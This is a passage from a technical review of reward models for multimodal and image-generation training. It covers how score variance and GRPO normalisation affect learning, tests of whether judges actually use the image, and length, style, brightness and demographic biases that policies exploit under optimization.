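Across the six reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one epoch, while accuracy on the policy's own responses correlated at −0.28. This comparison understates how much accuracy matters, because the five trained models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses. Only the artificial sixth model separates the two measures. The experiment shows that accuracy alone can't guarantee fast learning, but it doesn't show that variance is the better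 guide when choosing among ordinary reward models. An average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94, higher than either alone.

The five trained models show why a developer should test on the policy's own responses. On the dataset's responses, the model with the lowest variance was the most accurate and the one with the highest variance was the least accurate. A benchmark made from those responses would therefore have favoured a reward model that was poor at training the policy.

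The best reward model also depends on the policy. If a reward model gives very different scores to two kinds of response, a policy that often produces both gets a clear training signal, while a policy that never produces either gets almost none. Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama language models with four public reward models, and which reward model produced the largest gain in true quality depended on the policy. Scores from one of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy and rose the most during training. But RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate, so it didn't produce the largest gains in true quality.

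### When GRPO amplifies small differences

In image generation, small score differences can cause a different problem, because GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation removes their size. Suppose four images score 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804. Their mean is 0.8025 and their standard deviation is about 0.0011, which gives these advantages:

−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34

Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give exactly the same advantages, even if the differences of 0.001 are only noise.

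Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with GRPO, using groups of eight images. With HPSv2 as the scorer, scores kept rising while the images became badly oversaturated, and quality collapsed at around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images gradually became unnaturally dark. The problem appeared earlier with HPSv2, which also gave more tightly clustered scores, but the two scorers differ in many other ways.

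A group with tightly clustered scores gets the same total weight as any other group. The paper derives a gradient with a factor of 1/σ, where σ is the group's standard deviation, and concludes that tight groups produce disproportionately large updates. But the centred scores shrink along with σ, which cancels the factor, as the two groups of four images show. Equal weight is still harmful when a larger share of the tight group's spread is noise.

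Their remedy is to compare the images directly. UnifiedReward-Think, which writes out its reasoning, judges every pair in the group, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. These are the results on two tests of how well generated images match their prompts:

| Reward used for training | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original FLUX.1-dev) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 |
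| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward-Think comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Wang and colleagues list the wider spread of win rates as one reason for the improvement. That spread can't explain the improvement by itself, because GRPO normalises win rates too. Four images in a strict order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and their advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Even nearly identical images get a full spread of rewards if the judge ranks them in some order.

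Win rates limit the effect of outliers. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 1.20 give the last image an advantage of 1.73 and the other three between −0.64 and −0.52. Win rates reduce the last image's advantage to 1.34, though they also exaggerate the small differences among the other three. The limit on outliers may be why win rates calculated from UnifiedReward's scores substantially reduced the drift towards dark images. On UniGenBench, however, converting scores to win rates accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.84 points gained over training on UnifiedReward's scores. The rest came with the switch to UnifiedReward-Think, so better comparisons probably matter more for the benchmark results than win rates do.

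UniGenBench's prompts come from the same pipeline as the training prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scores the images, so the smaller gain of 3.25 points on GenEval is better evidence of general improvement.

Wang and colleagues also reversed a random 10% of the pairwise verdicts during training. The UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92 and the GenEval score to 70.12. This shows that the method tolerates random errors, which tend to cancel over many comparisons. A judge that consistently preferred dark images would be a harder test. The 10% rate is also low compared with the ImageReward data, where annotators disagreed about 35% of the time.

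Pairwise judging increased the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16. The reported number of requests matches one judgement per pair, so any bias in the judge towards the first or second image could affect the win rates unless the order was random.

### Measuring whether the spread reflects quality

The findings about slow learning and amplified noise are compatible. A group scored from 0.801 to 0.804 has almost no effect on the policy under a basic policy gradient, but under GRPO it has as much effect as a group scored from 0.2 to 0.8. If the small differences rank the images correctly, GRPO recovers a signal that would otherwise be too weak to use. If the order is arbitrary, GRPO trains the policy on the reward model's errors, whereas a basic policy gradient learns almost nothing from the group. A wider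 spread of scores therefore helps only to the extent that it reflects differences in image quality.

A developer can first measure the scoring noise by scoring the same responses several times with changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different batch size, a different software version or a high-quality re-encoding of the image. Skywork's reward model scored the same answer 23.89 with one version of the attention code and 23.76 with another, so a difference of about 0.1 between its scores may be noise.

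If the noise is independent of quality, its share of a group's variance is

noise variance / total score variance within the group

Suppose scoring the same response repeatedly gives a standard deviation of 0.10. Noise then accounts for 11% of the variance in a group of responses whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, but 69% in a group with a standard deviation of 0.12, where GRPO mostly amplifies noise.

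Repeated scoring can't detect a consistent bias. If a scorer adds 0.003 to every dark image, it will do so each time, and the difference will look reliable. The developer therefore also needs human comparisons of responses from the current policy. One way to use them is to sort the groups of responses by the spread of their scores, divide the groups into thirds and calculate pairwise accuracy in each third. With 600 prompts and one random pair from each, the 95% confidence interval for each third would be about 7 percentage points either way. A reliability diagram from the same labels would show how accuracy changes with the score difference.

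If accuracy in the tightest third is close to 50%, the developer could leave those groups out of training or set a minimum for the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. With a minimum of 0.05, the advantages for the scores from 0.801 to 0.804 would shrink to between −0.03 and 0.03, while those for the scores from 0.2 to 0.8 wouldn't change. If accuracy in the tightest third is 65%, leaving those groups out would discard useful information.

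These checks need repeating during training. In the image-editing experiment by Bai and colleagues, the spread of one scorer's scores within groups halved by step 300, so a minimum spread chosen at the start could later suppress most groups.

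## Does the reward model use the image?

A reward model can rank two answers about an image correctly without using the image, if the wording gives away which answer people preferred. POVID is an extreme case. *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (2024) introduced this dataset, whose rejected answers contain plausible hallucinations written by GPT-4V. For example, if the question is what colour a bus is and the correct answer is that it's red, the rejected answer might add that a dog is sitting beside it. A reward model can learn to mark down such unrequested details without checking whether they appear in the image.

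Li, Wen and colleagues found this pattern in reward models trained on POVID. When they slightly reworded both answers in one example, the reward model no longer scored the right answer higher. The unrequested detail is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the preferred response in the training data but isn't what makes that response better.

### Training and testing without images

To find out how common such shortcuts are, Li, Wen and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of three datasets, starting from InternVL2-8B every time. GPT-4V supplied the preferences in VLFeedback, and in RLHF-V people corrected the errors in models' answers. The team tested each reward model on held-out questions from all three datasets:

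| Trained on | VLFeedback test | POVID test | RLHF-V test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1% | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| POVID | 60.0% | 100.0% | 47.8% |
| RLHF-V | 67.5% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

Accuracy averages 91.4% in distribution (training and test pairs from the same dataset) and 68.1% out of distribution. The model trained on POVID is perfect on POVID but slightly below chance on RLHF-V. The model trained on VLFeedback transfers best, and the dataset's size doesn't explain why. VLFeedback is by far the largest dataset, but cutting its training questions from 79,000 to 3,000 lowered average accuracy on the other two datasets only from 79.3% to 78.8%.

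The team then removed the images from training, from testing or from both, and measured accuracy in distribution:

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | 91.4% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% | 88.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% | 90.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% | 90.1% |

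Removing the images only at test time lowers accuracy by 2.8 points. A model that never saw images in preference training does even better, at 90.1%, perhaps because the missing images aren't a change for it. So on these test sets a model can get almost all of its accuracy from the wording alone, and a developer who tested only in distribution would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Answer length partly explains the text-only models' accuracy, but they stayed nearly as accurate on test sets balanced for length. They did much worse on the other datasets, where the same cues no longer identify the preferred answer.

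### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

High accuracy without images shows that shortcuts are available, but not how much a reward model relies on those shortcuts when it has the images. Li, Wen and colleagues measure this reliance with Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They train a text-only reward model on the same data as the ordinary model and use it to split an out-of-distribution test set into the pairs it gets right and the pairs it gets wrong. SFD is the ordinary model's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second.

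Suppose the text-only model gets 240 of 400 pairs right. The ordinary model gets 216 of those 240 right (90%). On the other 160, where the wording is misleading, it gets 80 right (50%), which is no better than chance even with access to the image. Its overall accuracy is 74% and its SFD is 40 points.

Across the six combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points, with a mean of 39.5. Some gap would appear even without shortcuts, because both models tend to fail on difficult or mislabelled pairs. Mislabelling alone wouldn't produce gaps this large. If 10% of labels were wrong at random, and the two models had true accuracies of 60% and 90% with unrelated errors, SFD would be about 6 points. The effect of difficult pairs is harder to rule out, so SFD is better for comparing two reward models on the same split than as an absolute measure of dependence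 on text.

Finer image detail helped only a little. Splitting each image into more patches generally improved out-of-distribution accuracy, but going from 6 patches to 12 barely reduced SFD.

### Giving more weight to pairs that the wording can't settle

The remedy that Li, Wen and colleagues propose is to train a text-only model alongside the ordinary one and use its failures to choose which pairs matter most. Each pair's loss in the ordinary model is multiplied by

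weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + ordinary loss)

If the ordinary model has a margin of 1 on two pairs, its loss is 0.31 on both. On the first pair, the text-only model has a margin of 2 and a loss of 0.13, which gives a weight of 0.29. On the second, it ranks the answers in the wrong order, with a margin of −1 and a loss of 1.31, which gives a weight of 0.81. The second pair then counts almost three times as much as the first. If both models do equally badly on a pair, the weight is 0.5, which limits the influence of pairs that are just hard or mislabelled. The developer discards the text-only model after training, so scoring takes no extra compute.

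Average accuracy out of distribution rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy in distribution fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. SFD fell in all six combinations. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points out of distribution, so the method doesn't depend on one model size. But it can only reweight existing data, so it may find few informative pairs to emphasize in a dataset like POVID, where the wording alone is enough to judge 99.5% of test pairs.

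### How much do judges gain from the image?

The evidence so far comes from trained reward models with scoring heads. For prompted judges, an often-repeated figure is that images add less than 5% to accuracy on VL-RewardBench. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, cite it as evidence that judges underuse what they see. It comes from Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, who ran six judges with and without the image:

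| Judge | With image | Without image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.1% | 57.9% | 3.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 53.7% | 2.5 points |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 59.5% | 55.4% | 4.0 points |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44.8% | 42.6% | 2.1 points |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 48.8% | 46.3% | 2.5 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 56.0% | 54.1% | 1.9 points |

The original result supports the claim if "5%" means percentage points, since Llama's gain is about 7% in relative terms. The result covers six judges, none of them recent. Zou and colleagues first corrected labels they considered wrong, so their figures may not match those from the public version of the test.

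VL-RewardBench is also poorly suited to measuring the value of images, because its difficulty filter probably removed many pairs that a quick look at the image would settle. But on MLLM-as-a-Judge, which lacks this filter, the gains were no larger, ranging from −1.0 to 2.9 points.

The image can change many verdicts even when it raises accuracy only slightly. GPT-4o's 3.2-point gain is a net gain of 40 pairs out of 1,247. The image could have corrected 40 verdicts and spoiled none, or corrected 140 and spoiled 100. The net gain is therefore only a lower limit on how many verdicts changed.

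Zou and colleagues suggest that judges neglect the image because they favour the more informative answer. In one of their examples, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly says that no name is visible, and the other gives an invented name and says it's inscribed on a bench. The judge prefers the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replies that no name is shown in the image. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% of pairs where they preferred the less informative one. Its overall accuracy was 66.5% because most pairs are of the first kind. Images helped more on the second kind, as expected if those are the pairs that require checking the facts.

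### Removing, swapping and editing the image

A developer can run three kinds of test on an existing reward model. The easiest is to remove the image, or replace it with a blank one, and score the same pairs again. If accuracy hardly falls, the model can rank those pairs from the text alone, so the test set can't show whether it uses images. If accuracy falls a lot, the model may have needed the content of the image, or the blank input may have disrupted its scoring. A grey rectangle attached to a question about a car is unfamiliar input, and some reward models may respond by giving every answer a lower score.

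Swapping in an image from another question avoids the blank input, but both answers may then be wrong, so there is often no correct order. If the margin stays the same, the model is probably scoring the wording. A smaller margin suggests that the image matters. The margin needn't fall to zero, since one answer may still be clearer or more honest about uncertainty. A more informative swap uses an image that makes the rejected answer right, as a photograph of a Ferrari would in the car example.

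The most controlled test changes one visible fact so that the correct order reverses. Take a photograph of a silver car and a copy in which the car is red, with two answers that differ only in the colour. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

| Image | "The car is silver" | "The car is red" | Margin for "silver" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, silver car | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Edited, red car | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

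The model still scores "silver" higher after the edit, so it fails a test that counts reversed orders. But the margin fell by 0.8, so the image did affect the scores, and in the right direction. If the evidence for each colour is equally strong, half the sum of the margins (0.6) is the preference for the word "silver" whatever the image shows, and half the difference (0.4) is the effect of the image, which is too small to reverse the order.

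When a reward model scores generated images, the image is the response being scored, so the equivalent test is to remove or swap the prompt. If the model still ranks two images in the same order after the prompt is swapped for one that fits only the lower-scoring image, it is ranking them by general appearance.

### When an edit goes unnoticed

If the scores don't respond to an edit, it is tempting to conclude that the model ignores the image. Khanbayov and Kurban argue that the model may simply have missed the edit. In their test, a judge grades a short piece of reasoning that makes a false claim about an image, for example about the height of a bar in a chart. They then edit the image so that the claim becomes true, leave the text alone and check whether the verdict changes. To allow for judges that change their verdicts at random, they also re-encode the original image without altering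 its content:

verdict grounding score = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by re-encoding

On 100 charts, GPT-4o changed 35% of its verdicts after the edit and 8% after re-encoding, so its score is the difference, 0.27. A judge that never uses the image scores 0, and one that always follows it scores 1. A judge that is always wrong would also score 1, because the score counts changed verdicts, whether or not they are correct.

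An edit to the image can change the judge's verdict only if it changes what the judge takes the image to show. If a bar grows by a few pixels and the judge still reads the old value, its verdict will stay the same even if it depends entirely on the image. The paper calls this the perceptibility confound. The verdict also stays the same if the judge detects the new value but its expectations override it.

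To separate these judges from ones that never look, Khanbayov and Kurban add a detection test on the unedited image. The judge scores the reasoning with the false claim and a version with the true one, and the detection rate is how often the true version scores higher. If nothing in the text reveals which is true, a judge that can't see the image should manage at most 50%. These are results for five of their nine judges on the 100 charts:

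| Judge | Verdicts changed by blank image | Verdicts changed by another image | Verdict grounding score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 62% | 62% | 0.61 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34% | 63% | 0.49 | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 62% | 0.27 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 35% | 0.04 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 7% | 26% | −0.05 | 51% |

Blanking the image is a poor test on its own, because a model can react to a missing image without using what the image shows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 evidently does this. It changed nearly all of its verdicts when the chart was blanked, but hardly any changed to match when the chart was edited.

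The detection rate was at least as high as the grounding score in 35 of the 36 combinations of judge and dataset. The paper treats the difference, after allowing for re-encoding, as the share of images that a judge can read before the edit but not after it. For GPT-4o on the charts, this share is 58% minus 35%, or 23%. By this measure, the typical judge acts on about half of the edits whose subject it can otherwise read.

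That interpretation assumes that a judge which misreads the image scores both versions equally, but real judges may guess. One that read 16% of the charts correctly and guessed on the rest would also reach 58% (0.16 + 0.84 × 0.5). A judge that always guessed would have a detection rate of 50% and a grounding score of 0, which fits the predicted ordering. When Khanbayov and Kurban ran five of the judges without images, detection rates varied from 0% to 64%, so some judges probably do guess.

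This also weakens the paper's count of false alarms. The paper counts six cases in which a grounding score below 0.20 would lead a developer to reject a judge whose detection rate is above 50%. Four of those rates are between 51% and 58%, each measured on 104 items or fewer, and are compatible with guessing. Only the other two are clearly higher, at 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a set of visual illusions and similar images, and 100% for Llama 3.2 Vision on 22 maps.

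The Llama result, the paper's main example, has little to do with perception. Llama's average raw score fell from 8.2 to 6.5 after the edits, but its scores seldom crossed the threshold the researchers used to turn scores into verdicts, so its grounding score was exactly 0. They also report a gap of 0.86 between its detection rate and how often it correctly named the relevant fact when asked. With a detection rate of 1.00, that would mean it named the fact correctly only 14% of the time, so it is unclear what it was detecting.

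An experiment with edits of different sizes didn't support the idea that judges miss edits because they are hard to see, either. If that were the reason, larger changes to a bar should produce more changed verdicts. For three of the four judges they didn't, and for the fourth the rate barely varied with edit size. Still, a verdict that doesn't follow an edit has several possible causes, and how often poor visibility is the cause remains unknown.

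A developer can narrow down the causes with quick tests. With a judge, the developer can first ask what the edited image shows. If the judge names the new colour or value correctly but still doesn't change its verdict, visibility isn't the problem. A pointwise reward model can't answer questions, but the developer can compare its scores for two short statements that differ only in that fact. In both cases, it's better to record raw scores than verdicts, and to repeat the detection test without the image.

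That last check can expose mistakes in the test itself. In an early version of the map test, which asks for the capital of a highlighted state, text-only judges detected nearly every false claim. The false capital was usually missing from the question's multiple-choice options, so the judges could reject it without seeing the map. Fixing this reduced the test from 48 items to 22.

### Making a judge check the image

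*MJ1* tries to fix the problem by changing the order in which a judge works. It argues that a judge attends less to the image as it writes more text, so a score given after a long explanation may depend little on the image. Its judge first describes the images, then lists the claims in each response, checks each claim against its descriptions, applies the evaluation criteria and finally gives scores. The paper calls this a grounded verification chain.

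They first tried the chain as a prompt, without any training, on 500 pairs from each of two MMRB2 tasks. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing (about 19 pairs) and from 53.4% to 55.1% on multimodal reasoning (about 8 pairs). The second gain is small enough that it could easily be chance.

Training raised overall accuracy on MMRB2 to 77.0%, from 58.5% for the base model. It used about 70,000 examples and rewarded correct verdicts, the required format and consistency when the two responses were swapped. No version was trained on the same examples without the verification chain, so the 18.5-point gain can't be attributed to better use of images. Much of it may come from ordinary training on preference data.

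The model had been choosing the first response about twice as often as the second, and the consistency reward addresses this bias. But a model can earn the full reward without using the image. If it always picks the longer response, it will pick the same one in either order.

*MJ1* reports, as evidence of grounding, that the untrained model's accuracy fell close to chance when the images were blank or shuffled. But in image editing the candidates are images, so removing them leaves the judge with almost nothing to compare. *MJ1* doesn't report this test for the trained judge, and Khanbayov and Kurban didn't include it in their audit.

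In a related method from Zou and colleagues, the judge corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrections into a reference answer and compares the originals with it. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 61.1% to 67.0%, while asking it to write a caption before judging lowered accuracy to 59.4%. Describing the image evidently isn't enough, and the benefit seems to come from checking the particular claims in the answers. The method roughly doubled the time per judgement for the one model they timed. On the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o improved from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing.

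## Which irrelevant features raise the score?

A reward model can use the image and still give extra points for something unrelated to quality. GPT-4o seems to do this when it favours the more informative of two answers although people preferred the other. Length, formatting, brightness and the apparent race of a person in a picture can also raise the score. Responses that differ in one of these features usually differ in other ways too, so a developer has to isolate the feature's effect on the score.

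### Matched pairs and regression

The most direct test uses matched pairs, which are two inputs that differ in only one feature. A developer might take 100 answers, add headings to each without changing the wording, and score both versions. Suppose the versions with headings score 0.4 points higher on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. The 95% interval for the average increase is then about 0.2 to 0.6 points, so headings almost certainly raise the score.

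The 0.4 points that headings add to the score aren't necessarily a bias, because readers may find headings useful. Under the plain Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.4 means that about 60% of people would choose the version with headings. The developer can check this by showing people the same pairs. If they split evenly, the model scores headings too highly.

Some features are hard to change in isolation. Nobody can make an answer 100 words longer without adding something to it. A regression estimates the effect from existing responses instead:

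score = prompt offset + a × quality + b × length + error

The offset accounts for each prompt's arbitrary zero point. The coefficient b is the expected difference in score per extra word between responses to the same prompt that people rated equally good.

A regression of score on length that leaves out quality can make an unbiased scorer look biased. Suppose a scorer adds 0.5 points for each correct detail and ignores length, and each detail takes 20 words. An answer that is 100 words longer then has five more details and scores 2.5 points higher. Scores correlate perfectly with length, even though padding an answer would not raise its score. A regression can separate length from detail only if some of the answers are long without being detailed.

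Human ratings of quality don't fully solve this problem. If the ratings are noisy, some of the effect of quality will show up as an effect of length. If the raters like long answers, controlling for their ratings will hide a length bias that the scorer shares with them.

Whether a feature is relevant can also depend on the prompt. Bright light suits a picture of a beach at noon but not one of a candlelit cellar, so a correlation between brightness and score across a whole dataset is weak evidence of bias.

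### Length and style

Li, Fan and colleagues trained linear scorers to prefer real captions to altered ones. On the safety and bias category of Multimodal RewardBench, the scorer with a 2-billion-parameter backbone got 99.8% of the pairs right, while the one with an 8-billion-parameter backbone, trained on the same captions, got only 18.7% right.

They attribute the difference to length, because the correlation between score and length changed sign between the two model sizes. They measured this on a related set of scorers, trained with eight random seeds. The correlation was −0.57 at 2 billion parameters and +0.44 at 8 billion, while accuracy in the category fell from 96.7% to 56.9%.

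Little in the training data explains either result. Altered captions were on average only about 5% shorter than the real ones, and roughly two thirds of the pairs matched exactly in length. If anything, this small difference should have led both scorers to favour longer text, but the smaller one gave higher scores to shorter responses. Evidently, keeping lengths nearly equal within training pairs doesn't stop a scorer from responding to length elsewhere, since nothing in the training objective pushes the effect of length to zero.

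This category also reverses the overall ranking. It has 508 of the 4,711 released pairs, so the 81-point gap there changes the difference in overall accuracy by 8.7 points. The smaller scorer leads overall, 70.8% to 65.9%, but the larger one leads, 65.8% to 60.2%, when this category and the short visual questions are excluded.

Length may still not be the cause. A scorer that penalizes noncommittal answers would also do badly in this category, where the preferred answers are "unclear". If those answers tend to be short, its scores would correlate with length too. To separate the two explanations, the developer could use matched pairs, lengthening the "unclear" answers without making them more definite and checking whether their scores change.

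An obvious fix for length bias is to divide each score by the logarithm of the response's length. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tried this while training the models for *BaseReward* and found no improvement in accuracy. This may be partly because the division penalizes length only when the score is positive. It brings a negative score closer to zero, which rewards length. With a raw score of −2, for example, a 100-word answer gets −0.43 and a 10-word answer gets −0.83. The model can also learn raw scores that undo the division. Benchmark accuracy is a poor test of the fix, because a model that stops rewarding length will lose accuracy wherever the preferred answers happen to be longer.

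The text-only RM-Bench measures sensitivity to style more directly by comparing three conditions. In the easy condition, style cues help identify the better response. In the normal condition, both responses have the same style. In the hard condition, the worse response has the more attractive style, so the model must rely on content to choose correctly.

The drop in accuracy from easy to hard is more informative than the average. Suppose one model scores 80%, 78% and 76% in the three conditions, and another scores 95%, 78% and 61%. Both average 78%, and they are equally accurate on content when the styles match. But the second model relies far more on style, and a policy trained on its scores could raise its reward a lot with attractive formatting.

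### Responses that contain images

Multimodal responses can have a feature that text-only ones lack, which is a picture. In MMRB2's reasoning task, some pairs set a text-only solution against one that includes images, such as a sketch of the problem. Either format can be the preferred one. Hu and colleagues found that every judge they tested favoured the response with images:

| Judge | Accuracy when the preferred response has images | Accuracy when it is text only |
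|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.2% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 70.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.9% | 10.5% |

These figures combine pairs where the rejected response has a wrong answer with pairs where only its reasoning is flawed. Hu and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro's gap as 17.9 points, but that matches the gap on the flawed-reasoning pairs alone (84.9% against 67.0%). Over both kinds of pair, the gap is about 16 points, compared with 49.3 for GPT-5.

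Gemma 3 27B chose the response with images more than 80% of the time, whether that response was right or wrong. When both responses had the same format, its accuracy was between 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

GPT-5 can clearly judge the content. Its accuracy is 88.2% (log-odds 2.01) when only the correct response has images and 38.9% (log-odds −0.45) when only the incorrect one does. If correctness and images each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of choosing a response, the effect of correctness is half the sum of these log-odds (0.78), and the effect of images is half the difference (1.23). Images therefore affect GPT-5's choices more than correctness does. Without the image effect, its accuracy would be about 69%. For Gemini 3 Pro, correctness has an effect of 1.35 and images only 0.49.

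These pairs aren't matched, however, because the two responses are separate attempts at the problem, often by different systems. Solutions with sketches may also be longer or better laid out. A cleaner test would take a text-only solution and add a picture with no new information, such as a copy of the picture in the question. If the judge prefers the version with the copy, it is rewarding the mere presence of an image.

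### Brightness, composition and colour

Appearance can raise the score of a generated image, much as length can raise the score of a text response. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Follow-Your-Preference++* using inpainting, where a model fills in a masked part of a picture. For each picture, an inpainting model produced 16 candidates, and a reward model picked the best and the worst. They then trained the inpainting model to prefer the best one. They repeated this with nine reward models and two inpainting models, BrushNet and FLUX.1 Fill.

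HPSv2 and PickScore pulled the results in different directions. Models trained on HPSv2's choices made brighter, busier and more vivid pictures than models trained on PickScore's, according to ratings by GPT-4. The ensemble in this table picks images by their average rank across all nine reward models:

| Inpainting model | Choices from | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
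| BrushNet | Ensemble | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | Ensemble | 76.4 | 74.1 | 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that HPSv2 favours bright, complex and vivid images and PickScore favours the opposite. The table shows only that the two scorers differ, because it has no ratings for the inpainting models before training. Training with PickScore might darken BrushNet's pictures, or it might brighten them less than training with HPSv2 does.

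The scorers' training data fit that more cautious reading. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the images in 1,000 preference pairs from each scorer's training set. In HPSv2's data, GPT-4 rated the preferred images 1.4 points higher than the rejected ones for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were 0.0, 0.2 and −0.2. HPSv2 could therefore have learned its preferences from its annotators, but PickScore's annotators showed no clear preference for dim or muted pictures.

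Whether HPSv2's preference for vivid colour counts as a bias depends on the generator. GPT-4 also graded the overall quality of the inpainted pictures out of 100. BrushNet scored 79.4 before training, 79.9 after training on HPSv2's choices and 82.7 after training on PickScore's. FLUX.1 Fill scored 83.9 before training and did slightly better with HPSv2 (84.7) than with PickScore (84.2). Yuan and colleagues explain that BrushNet's pictures are already vivid, so training on HPSv2's choices makes them too vivid, while FLUX.1 Fill's plainer pictures benefit from more colour.

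### Perceived race and gender

If a prompt only asks for a doctor, the race or gender of the person pictured shouldn't affect the image's score. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using image scorers including PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 (which the paper calls HPS), VQAScore and CLIP.

The test images came from three existing collections of matched image sets. Within each set, the scene stays nearly the same while the person's perceived race or gender changes. CausalFace contains faces, and SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS show people at work or in other settings. The images were scored against prompts that named occupations or used adjectives such as "honest", "competent" and "dishonest".

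For each scorer, collection and prompt, they fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

Here β₂ measures the difference in score between women and men, and β₃ measures how that difference varies with race. Each regression covers a single prompt, so differences in zero point between prompts can't affect the coefficients. The team scaled all scores to a standard deviation of 1, which makes the coefficients comparable between scorers.

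For each occupation, the scorers tended to give higher scores to the gender that holds most of those jobs in US labour statistics. However, they also gave men higher scores for many occupations with a female majority, but didn't give women higher scores for occupations with a male majority. The effects were strongest for the plain faces in CausalFace and weaker in SocialCounterfactuals, perhaps because a uniform or workplace in the image gives the scorer better evidence of the occupation.

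On average across scorers, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences named occupations, but that number means little without the share of occupations among all the prompts. Some of the significant coefficients may be false positives, because the team ran hundreds of regressions and about one in twenty would pass its threshold of p < 0.05 by chance. The consistent link with employment figures is therefore better evidence than any single coefficient.

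A second analysis ranked the images within each matched set by score, then averaged the ranks for each racial group. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was negative. VQAScore also ranked White people highest for positive prompts, but for negative prompts it ranked them much lower, below Black people. CLIP generally ranked Black people last.

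Average ranks don't show how large the score differences are, but even small ones can affect best-of-N selection and GRPO.

Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the matched sets are imperfect. Images in a set can also differ in earrings, facial hair or background, and one group's pictures might contain more visual defects. Such defects could explain why HPSv2 ranks a group low for every prompt. They can't easily explain VQAScore's results, because the same pictures moved up or down when only the adjective changed. Nor can they easily explain the occupation results on CausalFace. Human ratings of image quality would help show whether defects explain the HPSv2 and ImageReward results.

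### What happens when images are optimized for the score

Abdel Magid and colleagues then looked at how these preferences change pictures. They used ReNO, which leaves the image generator as it is and makes 100 adjustments to the random noise that the picture starts from, each in the direction that raises the score. They applied it to three generators that produce an image in a single step.

One experiment used about 500 prompts for full-body photographs of men and women in everyday situations, such as holding a book or riding a bike. An automatic classifier checked the pictures for sexual content before and after optimization. With PickScore as the reward, the share of flagged pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Exposed skin, as a share of the visible person, increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. The classifier may flag women more readily,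 but the skin measurement doesn't depend on it and also shows a larger increase for women.

The paper includes a comparison score based only on fine detail in the image, to show what optimization does without a learned preference. The main text describes this score as rewarding more fine detail, but the appendix describes it as rewarding less, so it's hard to know what the comparison represents.

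In another experiment, each prompt named one of 15 occupations without mentioning race or gender. To vary the starting pictures, the team searched for noise that made the generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when prompted only for a doctor. They then optimized the noise for each scorer and checked whether the person's perceived race or gender changed.

HPSv2 turned 89.2% of the pictures of non-White people into pictures that the team's classifier labelled White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures of White people almost always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, and CLIP more than 26%.

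The generators probably contributed to this. They often draw White people when a prompt doesn't specify race, and the team used a special search to find noise that produced other groups. Some pictures may have drifted back to the default during optimization. But when the team optimized for lower scores instead, non-White people mostly stayed non-White, so the scorers appear to account for much of the change.

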